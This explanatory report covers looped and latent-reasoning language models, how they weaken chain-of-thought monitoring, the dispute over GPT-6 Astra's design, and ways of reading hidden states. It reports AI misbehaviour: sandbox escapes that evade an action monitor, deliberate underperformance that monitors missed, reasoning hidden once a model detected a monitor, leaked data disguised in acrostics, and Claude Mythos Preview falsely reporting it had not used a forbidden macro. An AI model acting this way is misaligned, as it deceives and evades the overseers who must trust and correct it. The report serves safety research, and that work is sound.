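| Ouro 2.6B, four loops | 14,592 |
| Deepest open models that reason in writing | Up to 17,000 |
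| Same size without loops, 5 continuous thoughts | 18,240 |
| Same size without loops, 1,000 continuous thoughts | 3.6 million |

By this measure, Ouro with four loops is within the range of existing models. The computation hidden from a monitor would be longer than in an ordinary model of Ouro's size, but no longer than in some much larger ones. A developer could also add loops without adding depth, for example by replacing 120 separate layers with 60 layers that run twice.

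The comparison is less reassuring for large models, because running all the layers of a model near the 17,000 maximum four times would raise its depth to about 68,000. Depth has grown slowly in open models, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling it through loops would equal years of ordinary growth. By the formula, doubling Ouro's loops doubles its depth, while doubling its width would add only about 5 percent and doubling the length of its text about 1 percent.

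Five continuous thoughts allow more operations in sequence between readable tokens than the deepest open models do, and 1,000 allow more than 200 times as many. A written chain of 1,000 tokens in the same model can contain just as many sequential operations, but it produces a readable token every 3,648 operations. With continuous thoughts, the model can go from the question to the answer without producing any readable tokens in between.

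An exit gate complicates the count because it lets a looped model use one loop for some tokens and four for others. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting the maximum used in practice. If a model averages 2.36 loops but sometimes uses four, the figure is therefore still 14,592. Raising the limit to 32 loops would increase it to about 117,000.

### How saving memory can remove the limit

The figure for four loops assumes that each loop stores its own attention keys and values, so the hidden path does not get longer as the model generates text.

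Some memory-saving methods break this assumption. For example, Geiping and colleagues let Huginn's later loops overwrite the values from earlier ones. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a token starting its first loop can then read the results of an earlier token's last loop. The hidden path therefore continues from token to token and grows in proportion to the text's length.

The same reasoning applies to Ouro when it keeps only the last loop's values. Each new token could then extend the hidden path by about three loops, or some 11,000 operations, so 1,000 tokens could extend it by about 11 million. Ouro was not trained with this shortcut, so there is no particular reason to think it has learned to reason along that path, but a model trained with a shared cache could learn to. Two looped models with the same layers and loop count can have very different limits because of a caching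 choice that looks like routine engineering.

### Limits of the depth measure

Opaque serial depth measures how many steps could happen in sequence, but most networks probably use their depth inefficiently. It also treats every operation alike. Sheffield and colleagues found a high depth for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but they attribute it to a flaw in their definition, because the figure comes from a long series of very small computations that make up little of the model's total work.

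Depth also doesn't measure how much a model computes in parallel. A wide model can do a lot of reasoning at modest depth if the problem allows a shortcut such as pointer doubling.

Training can improve how a model uses its depth. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model that learned to merge rewriting steps, so it needed to write less even though its opaque depth stayed the same. Researchers therefore need to measure depth and also test what models can do when they are not allowed to write.

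### Better pretraining improves unwritten reasoning

A model's no-chain-of-thought ability is how well it solves problems without writing out any reasoning. Pretraining trains this ability directly. If a document contains "37 × 46 = 1,702" with no working, the model has to predict the result using only hidden computation, and its loss is higher when it fails. A model that predicts such text better has probably learned to do more within each forward pass.

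In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by OpenAI on November 10, 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues measured monitorability indirectly. They tested how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought and how well it follows instructions about what its chain should contain, which they call controllability. Base models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability.

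Wang, Low and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure directly tests whether a monitor catches misbehavior, but they conclude that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. The finding also qualifies OpenAI's result from a year earlier, that the two reinforcement learning runs had barely changed monitorability. A developer that keeps reinforcement learning the same can still make a model harder to monitor by improving its pretraining.

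The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) gives further evidence. It shows a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and how well the finished models built on them perform without chain of thought. draganover argues that looped designs can raise this ability further, and asks every leading lab to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

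Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, describes a post that checks 25 open-weight models. The post also estimates that an internal OpenAI model can, without visible reasoning, do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50. Outsiders have trouble making such estimates because they cannot always switch off a commercial model's reasoning.

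A correlation across models cannot show that perplexity alone caused the improvement, since newer models also differ in size, data and post-training. But the direction of the correlation fits how pretraining works, and OpenAI's study suggests the same relationship.

Perplexity has been falling faster since early 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code, and proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

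Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. The exact trend is uncertain because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. If the trend is roughly right, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, including the move to longer written reasoning, which monitors could read. Progress since then has come increasingly from pretraining, which also improves what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

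Avoiding loops and continuous thoughts would not be enough to keep a model's reasoning visible, and neither would limiting perplexity alone. Results from Saunshi and colleagues suggest that perplexity can understate how well a looped model reasons in its hidden states, so developers would need to measure that ability directly.

### Findings from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

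One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. AISI rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had solved problems rated above about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty and apply only to mathematics, so they do not mean that the model can do other kinds of 40-minute tasks without writing.

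These problems are still much harder than the grade-school ones on which small latent-reasoning models such as LOTUS did well.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their chains of thought. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, without being asked.

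Another test gives some idea of how much protection a monitor offers when it cannot read the reasoning. AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model that AISI did not name reached 32 percent.

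These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 64 percent of all runs for Mythos 5.2. The tested version was a pre-release model with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions, so monitoring actions still offers some protection. But as OpenAI's evaluations also showed, it is a poor substitute for reading a chain of thought that contains the relevant reasoning.

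### Can developers train models to be monitorable?

Developers might train models to write out their reasoning even if the models no longer have to. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) begin by measuring how much a chain of thought reveals about the model's output. They use mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output.

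Suppose a model cheats on half of its coding tasks. Before reading the chain of thought, a monitor has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the model cheated on a given task. If the chain mentions cheating in half of the tasks where the model cheats, and in none of the others, then three quarters of all chains contain no mention, and a third of those come from tasks where the model cheated. Reading the chain leaves the monitor with 0.69 bits of uncertainty on average, so the chain provides 0.31 bits of information. Flagging every mention would catch half of the cheating with no false alarms and score 0.5 on OpenAI's scale.

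If the chain provided 0 bits of information, a monitor reading it could do no better than guessing. But Anwar and colleagues show that information in the chain does not guarantee good monitoring. A monitor may fail to extract the information, as could happen if the chain is in unfamiliar shorthand. It may also extract the information and still judge badly, which could happen if it has poor instructions about what counts as cheating.

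Two proposed training methods aim to make chains of thought more informative. The first rewards the model when a monitor that reads its chain reaches the correct verdict, which requires examples where that verdict is known. The second rewards chains that carry more information about the model's outputs, and it needs no such labels.

Rewarding a model for writing useful intermediate steps could offset some of the monitoring lost to better hidden reasoning, but monitoring would then depend on a trained habit. A model has to write these steps when it cannot solve a problem in one pass. Once it can solve the problem in hidden states, it writes them only because training rewarded it for doing so, and its answer may stay the same if the explanation is incomplete. Developers would then have to keep checking that the habit holds as the model improves, especially on tasks unlike those used in training.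 Sheffield and colleagues also advise caution about any training applied to the chain of thought itself, since it can make the chain less useful to monitors.

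## What did the dispute over GPT-6 Astra establish?

GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models on AISI's test of doing mathematics without written reasoning, and it may be the first leading commercial model to loop some of its layers. OpenAI's own tests show that it is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The public evidence does not show how much of that difference comes from the loops.

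### What OpenAI has disclosed

On September 1, 2026, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved Astra's performance but would make such models reveal less of their thinking. According to Hashim, the report relied on an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, who said the technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping.

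Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI answered a request for more detail by pointing to the same post. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This nearly confirms the story. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture.

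A factor of two is a meaningful limit on Astra's depth, but it still allows the model to reuse layers. If Astra has as many separate layers as GPT-4, it could run all of them twice, half of them three times or a quarter of them five times. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot calculate Astra's maximum depth from the ratio. Pachocki's post also did not define depth. If the figure covers a single forward pass, it excludes any hidden path that continues from token to token, such as the one Huginn's shared cache creates.

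OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers the data and reinforcement learning used in Astra's training but not how its layers are arranged. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has still not disclosed the number of layers or loops.

### What the system card shows

The card is much more detailed about monitoring, and it describes a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability.

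| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about the chain itself | 16.1 percent | 60.9 percent |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 48 percent | 93 percent |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor reading only the chain, after the model was told to evade detection | Nearly 100 percent | Under 11 percent |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

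The first two rows measure controllability, using instructions such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, scored 1.7 percent on OpenAI's test. Six months before Astra's release, OpenAI had treated such low scores as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. In one example from the card, Astra had to identify an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it answered correctly. The question mainly requires remembering a fact, so the example shows more about control than about hidden reasoning.

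For the third row, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. On programming tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures when the model was trying to evade it. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed, but provide little evidence of how often it would deliberately underperform without being told to.

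The last row comes from AISI, which warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. AISI's December figure was even higher, at about 40 minutes.

Astra's chains also revealed less than Sol's when nobody asked the model to hide anything, mainly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but it remained on two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those tests, a change to the task shifted Astra's answers, while its chains gave reasons that seemed independent of the change.

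A monitor given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but partly because Astra's misbehavior was easier to spot, which is not reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

OpenAI also asked Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read Astra's chain of thought caught every successful attack until Astra learned that the monitor was present. Astra then wrote much less in its chain of thought, and some successful attacks at the highest effort settings had none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

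Long reasoning was harder to conceal. OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it did programming work. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected this. The result supports the argument that a task too long for hidden computation leaves readable traces. However, the monitor was checking specifically for unrelated mathematics, and a harmful plan might need written reasoning only for parts that look innocent.

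### Greater ability or greater depth?

Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence rather than to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. A more capable model needs fewer written steps for the same task, so a monitor has less to read. This would explain Astra's short chains of thought even if the model had no loops. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also questions whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought.

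In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three causes for the weakening of chain-of-thought monitoring, none of them architectural. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning.

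Redwood Research calls the cause of Astra's decline unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor.

OpenAI's statements do not rule out every effect of architecture. In the card, the company says it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. This claim is narrower than Korbak's and does not cover the ability to reason without writing, which extra depth should improve most directly. Wang, Low and colleagues, including Pachocki, later found that some architectural changes improve that ability. OpenAI also found that controllability and unwritten reasoning rose together, so loops could have affected both.

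The timing somewhat supports OpenAI's explanation. Unlike earlier models, Astra became more controllable especially during reinforcement learning. Developers normally keep the number of layers and loops fixed at that stage, so the loops alone would not explain the rise. Reinforcement learning may still have taught the model to use its loops better.

The best way to distinguish between the explanations would be to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, until they predict text equally well, and then give both the same post-training. If the looped model were no better at reasoning without writing out its steps, and its chains of thought were as informative as the other model's, the extra depth from looping would be an unlikely cause. OpenAI could run this test on small models first, although the effect might differ at Astra's scale.

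A second test would plot unwritten reasoning ability against perplexity for OpenAI's models. If Astra falls on the line that OpenAI's models without loops follow, better pretraining is probably enough to explain its ability. If Astra is far above that line, something else contributed, and testing with new mathematics problems would help rule out contamination. Switching off some of Astra's loops would be less informative, because a model trained with loops may depend on them, as Ouro did.

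The nearly ninefold increase in AISI's measure does not settle the matter either, because no one knows how to convert its minutes into layers.

### The argument about precedent

Kahn reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety to date. Hashim explains that behind such reactions, some researchers think no company should trade monitorability for performance at all, because even a small exception weakens the norm.

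Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards nonprofit, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless" and pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

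The red line was informal. Korbak and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, a weaker request than a ban on looping. Pachocki co-wrote that paper, as did Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, who became one of the critics. In *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) cites Shlegeris's warning that a large increase in the number of loops would destroy monitorability. 吕 also reports, without naming a source, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are already discussing similar techniques.

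Pachocki also argued in his reply that if rivals wrongly believed OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, they might give it up too. Exaggerated reports could therefore start the race that the critics feared. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4 was not a great worry, but that a gradual slide toward many loops would be very bad.

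Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the norm itself, arguing that chain-of-thought monitoring is too fragile for the industry to coordinate around. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it before a replacement exists.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether limited looping would stay limited. The design has no natural stopping point, since a developer can add loops gradually. But a ban on all looping would be somewhat arbitrary, because a looped model is not necessarily deeper than an ordinary one. A limit on total depth would address the concern more directly.

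Commercial pressure favors more looping because, as Hashim points out, looping can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. The compute-matched experiments are much less encouraging. Even *SMELT* found savings of at most about 18 percent within its tested range.

Kahn adds that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy by training on a model's output. But OpenAI has hidden its models' raw chains from users since o1-preview, so loops may add little protection against copying. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chains mainly to avoid pressure to make them look acceptable, and that preventing copying was a secondary purpose.

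### Disclosure, standards and rules

Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning and communication their architectures allow, and proposes measuring this with its version of opaque serial depth. The figure is available before training, so it could inform the decision whether to train a model at all. Redwood also suggests that companies report when they train a model on the output of a much deeper one, because the new model could inherit some of the deeper model's dangers.

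A figure for Astra's depth would have settled much of the argument about its design. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open ones, which would put the limit at about 34,000 operations. Monitorability tests would still be necessary, because a model that can control its chain of thought would be no easier to monitor if its depth were low.

Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industrywide standard with detailed technical specifications. A body that would test advanced models before deployment could host such a standard. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing the creation of this body in September. Those talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and were not a response to Astra. Hassabis proposed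 a US-led organization similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

Pachocki supports requiring developers to meet safety standards before they continue, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing those standards. Winter (2026) likewise argues in *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that AI systems must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize them.

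The European Union has come closest to requiring developers to report monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the 2025 recommendation to evaluate and report monitorability into a filing with the EU's AI Office. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Reporting to a regulator differs from public disclosure, and it does not set a maximum depth.

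OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external uses of Astra that involve tools, and it has no current plans to offer a setting that switches off the model's written reasoning. It also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. As Gizmodo points out, OpenAI did not define the limit. The leading developers have no known agreement to cap or publish opaque serial depth.

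## Can latent reasoning be read?

OpenAI's researchers said they limited Astra's looping to keep its reasoning legible. Such limits would matter less if people could read a model's hidden states directly. Researchers have tried several ways to turn these states into words, and the results depend heavily on what training made readable.

### Using the model's own output layer

The simplest method is to run the model's existing output step after every loop, instead of only at the end, and list the words it ranks highest. Given "2 × 3 + 1 =", a model that calculates in steps might rank "6" highest after its second loop and "7" highest after its fourth.

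In an ordinary transformer, this readout, called the logit lens, is only an approximation, because the output step wasn't trained to decode the middle layers. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that the logit lens suits looped models better because every loop ends at the same place in the network. It suits Ouro best, because Ouro's training penalized errors in the prediction after each loop.

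However, the readout often shows only the word the model is about to write, without the reason for choosing it. Olszowiec and colleagues tested eight looped models. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro, the model's choice after the first loop already matched its final one for 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens. Later loops mostly made the same choice more certain, and this pattern also held on harder mathematics problems.

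### Recovering written steps

Fan and colleagues recovered much more from LOTUS, which loops over 150 blank positions before it answers a word problem. When they read the final states at those positions through the output layer, the correct token from the written solution ranked first 70.9 percent of the time and in the top five 85.8 percent of the time. In a 23-token solution, the top guess would be wrong about seven times. Some of these wrong guesses may be tokens from other valid solutions, because numbers from alternative solutions also scored higher than random numbers.

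Training rewarded this match directly. Fan and colleagues also trained a version in which a separate decoder learned to write the steps from the hidden states. This version's answers were just as accurate, but reading its final states directly through that decoder's output layer put the correct token first only 12.4 percent of the time. Two models can therefore solve problems equally well even if a simple readout works for only one of them.

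Even a correct readout does not prove that the model used the reasoning steps it contains. LOTUS produces its answer from its hidden states, not from the text that researchers extract from them.

### What Ouro's test measures

Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's latent steps are better aligned with its final answers than written reasoning is. They worry that a model may reach an answer first and then write a chain of thought to justify it. They define reasoning as faithful if it follows a correct procedure and determines the answer, so that changing a step would change the answer. They could not alter Ouro's hidden steps, so they tested whether its answer changed from loop to loop.

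In one test, the smaller Ouro model classified 1,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora by whether both questions meant the same thing. Many pairs were ambiguous. The model's answers after loops 2 and 3 agreed on 55.1 percent of pairs, but its answers after loops 2 and 4 agreed on only 36.1 percent. The answers hardly changed after the fourth loop.

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from hidden states. A probe predicted Qwen3-4B-Thinking's final answers almost perfectly without using its written reasoning, which suggests the reasoning rarely changed the answers. In Ouro, the state at the end of one loop did not reliably predict the next loop's answer.

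This is good evidence that the later loops do something. But the evidence is that the loops disagree, and a model can change its answer for bad reasons. With two possible answers, agreement of 36.1 percent is lower than the 50 percent expected from coin flips. One possible cause is a general shift in bias. If loop 2 answered "yes" to 80 percent of pairs and loop 4 to 20 percent, regardless of content, they would agree 32 percent of the time. A sequence such as "no, yes, yes" also doesn't show why the answer changed.

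The low agreement also weakens one use suggested by Zhu and colleagues, screening an early loop's predictions for safety before the user sees any text. On questions like these, an early loop predicts the final answer poorly. It is more accurate on most ordinary tokens, but those same words appear in the final text.

Wang and Reid (2026) later altered Ouro's states in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They found that each loop tends to rebuild the original content, so they had to repeat a change in every remaining loop for it to work. The content of a single loop may therefore matter less to the answer than the claim of faithfulness implies.

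### Harmful answers fall as loops increase

Zhu and colleagues also tested safety with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and the share with the worst rating fell as they raised the number of loops from one to eight. At four loops, that share was 0.9 percent (about three responses) for the smaller Thinking version and 0.3 percent (about one response) for the larger. The share for Qwen3-4B-Thinking was also 0.9 percent.

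The smaller Ouro model's hidden states for harmful and harmless questions moved further apart with more loops, and most of its unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary between the two groups. More computation seems to help the model recognize a harmful request, which is useful. But it does not make the model's reasoning readable, and a monitor can already read the request itself.

### Failed attempts on Huginn

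*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for hidden steps in Huginn, a model that loops over four core layers. The researchers gave it arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should have become likely before the answer, 7. In 67 problems it solved, both rose together in the first few loops, and the final answer ranked higher from the start. In most examples the order reversed around the sixth loop, and the researchers could not explain why.

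The results also depended on the decoding method. Decoding the fourth core layer's state directly through the output step produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", but first passing that state through Huginn's two closing layers produced digits. For the first core layer, direct decoding produced digits, while decoding through the closing layers produced general words such as "answer".

Huginn may have done little latent reasoning for the tools to find. It solved only 19 percent of these sums. On GSM8K without written steps, its accuracy rose from 3.1 percent at four loops to 4.9 percent at 32, then stayed flat up to 256. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9 percent under strict marking. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tools could have missed a subtler form of reasoning.

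Wang and Reid had more success with a method that estimates how a state will affect a later one and reads out that effect. They gave Ouro a sentence about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The sentence never includes the word "Italy", but they could read that word in the hidden states from the second loop on. To do this, they had to estimate each state's effect on the state at the end of the current loop. When they used the end of the last loop instead, the method showed only punctuation for the first three loops.

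Ouro's states are readable mainly where training required them to be. The direct readout matched the model's final choice up to 92 percent of the time at the end of an earlier loop, but only 71 percent of the time one layer before the end of the last loop.

### The readout blind spot

A readout can also miss information that the model carries forward. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) demonstrates this with the magnitude of the hidden state. Many models rescale the state to a standard magnitude before predicting a token, so the prediction depends only on the state's direction.

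The states (3, 4) and (300, 400) point the same way, so they give the same prediction. If the next loop adds (1, 0) to each, the first turns by about 8 degrees and the second by less than a tenth of a degree. States that the output step cannot distinguish can therefore respond very differently to further computation.

Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters and penalized errors in the prediction after every loop. The average size of the final state still reached about 39,000 in the smaller model and 56,000 in the larger. Adding a penalty on the state's size kept it near 20. In the models with huge states, extra loops barely changed the prediction.

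When Sharma and Vu held the state's size constant, predictions hardly changed, so the size contained little useful information and this is not an example of hidden reasoning. Rescaling the state between loops also removes the problem. But the output layer could miss something more important in the same way, because it shows what affects the next word, not everything that later computation can use.

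### Turning hidden states into sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions instead of single words. Anthropic researchers introduced them in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues). The method uses two extra copies of the model under study:

1. Researchers take one hidden state from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
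2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the state in place of a token and writes a description.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor trains to reduce its error.

The score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average state, and 1 if it reconstructs the state perfectly. Both copies first train on summaries of the preceding text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4 and teaches the verbalizer to write readable English. The finished versions for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still leave out a good deal.

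A false description could still produce a good reconstruction, because the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. They also edited a description to change what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote while it was composing a couplet that would end in "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, reconstructed hidden states from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed about half the time.

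Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activations in words, have found things that written reasoning left out. During one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and added a line of code stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader, but its output did not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed signs that Claude recognized a test on 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations.

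In another test, automated auditors searched for a motive that researchers had trained into a small Claude model. They found it 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without it.

The descriptions also contain many false details, and training did not make these less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than specifics, especially themes that recur over several tokens. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

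Later critics focus on the reconstruction test. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system whose descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple probes still classified the states better. A description can distinguish one state from others without explaining what that state contains.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested artificial cases in which the researchers knew what each state contained. In these cases, pairs of copies did develop private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstruction. This shows that each new autoencoder needs its own check, but it doesn't contradict the paraphrasing results for Claude.

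### DiffusionGemma: restricting what passes between steps

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also does much of its computation in parallel, though it is not a looped model in the sense that Ouro is. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in repeated steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes many possible tokens.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that if people cannot read these vectors, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, the ratio falls to 1.1. The 28.6 figure assumes 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

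To find out, they removed every token with a probability below 3 percent from each mixture. Performance on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. Even in the first steps, more than 85 percent of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text. So the model could perform as well using information that people can mostly read.

DiffusionGemma was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 on OpenAI's evaluations. However, the two models couldn't be compared on detecting misbehavior, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one available test. It also writes long answers in several blocks, finishing each block as ordinary text before starting the next.

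The final text can still omit steps. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would need the intermediate versions to see this. Engels and colleagues warn that their results depend on DiffusionGemma's design, which pushes the vectors toward known tokens. They also warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make future models harder to read.

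### Compared with reading a chain of thought

| Method | What people recover | How they can verify it | Use on large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | All written steps, but not those done in hidden states | Change the task and see whether the chain reveals the effect | Monitoring of deployed models, including GPT-6 Astra |
| Output layer after each loop | Likely next words, or whole steps if trained for | Compare with known steps, or alter the state | Research models of up to 3.5 billion parameters |
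| Natural language autoencoder | Themes in one state, with some false details | Rebuild the state, or edit the description and steer the model | Audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before release |
| DiffusionGemma's intermediate tokens | Most of what passes between steps | Remove everything else and measure performance | A released model with 26 billion parameters |

A model needs its chain of thought to solve a hard problem. But an autoencoder's description plays no part in the original computation, so the model works equally well if the description is wrong. The DiffusionGemma experiment is closer to a written chain of thought, because the researchers forced the model to rely on the tokens they could read.

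Researchers could run a similar test on Ouro by passing only its few most likely tokens from one loop to the next. If accuracy held up, the readout would capture most of the information Ouro needs for its answers. It might, since Wang and Reid found that Ouro's loops exchange information through states aligned with tokens. But a hidden state is useful partly because it can hold more information than a few tokens, so the restriction might remove some of the benefit of looping.

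The compute required is another obstacle. An autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens to describe each state, which Anthropic considers impractical for large-scale monitoring. A 1,000-token answer from Ouro has 4,000 end-of-loop states, so describing each one in 300 tokens would take 1.2 million tokens.

Monitoring would take much less work if models were trained to have readable states, and this training doesn't necessarily reduce performance. In LOTUS, the targets that made the hidden states readable also raised accuracy, though those targets came from written chains of thought.
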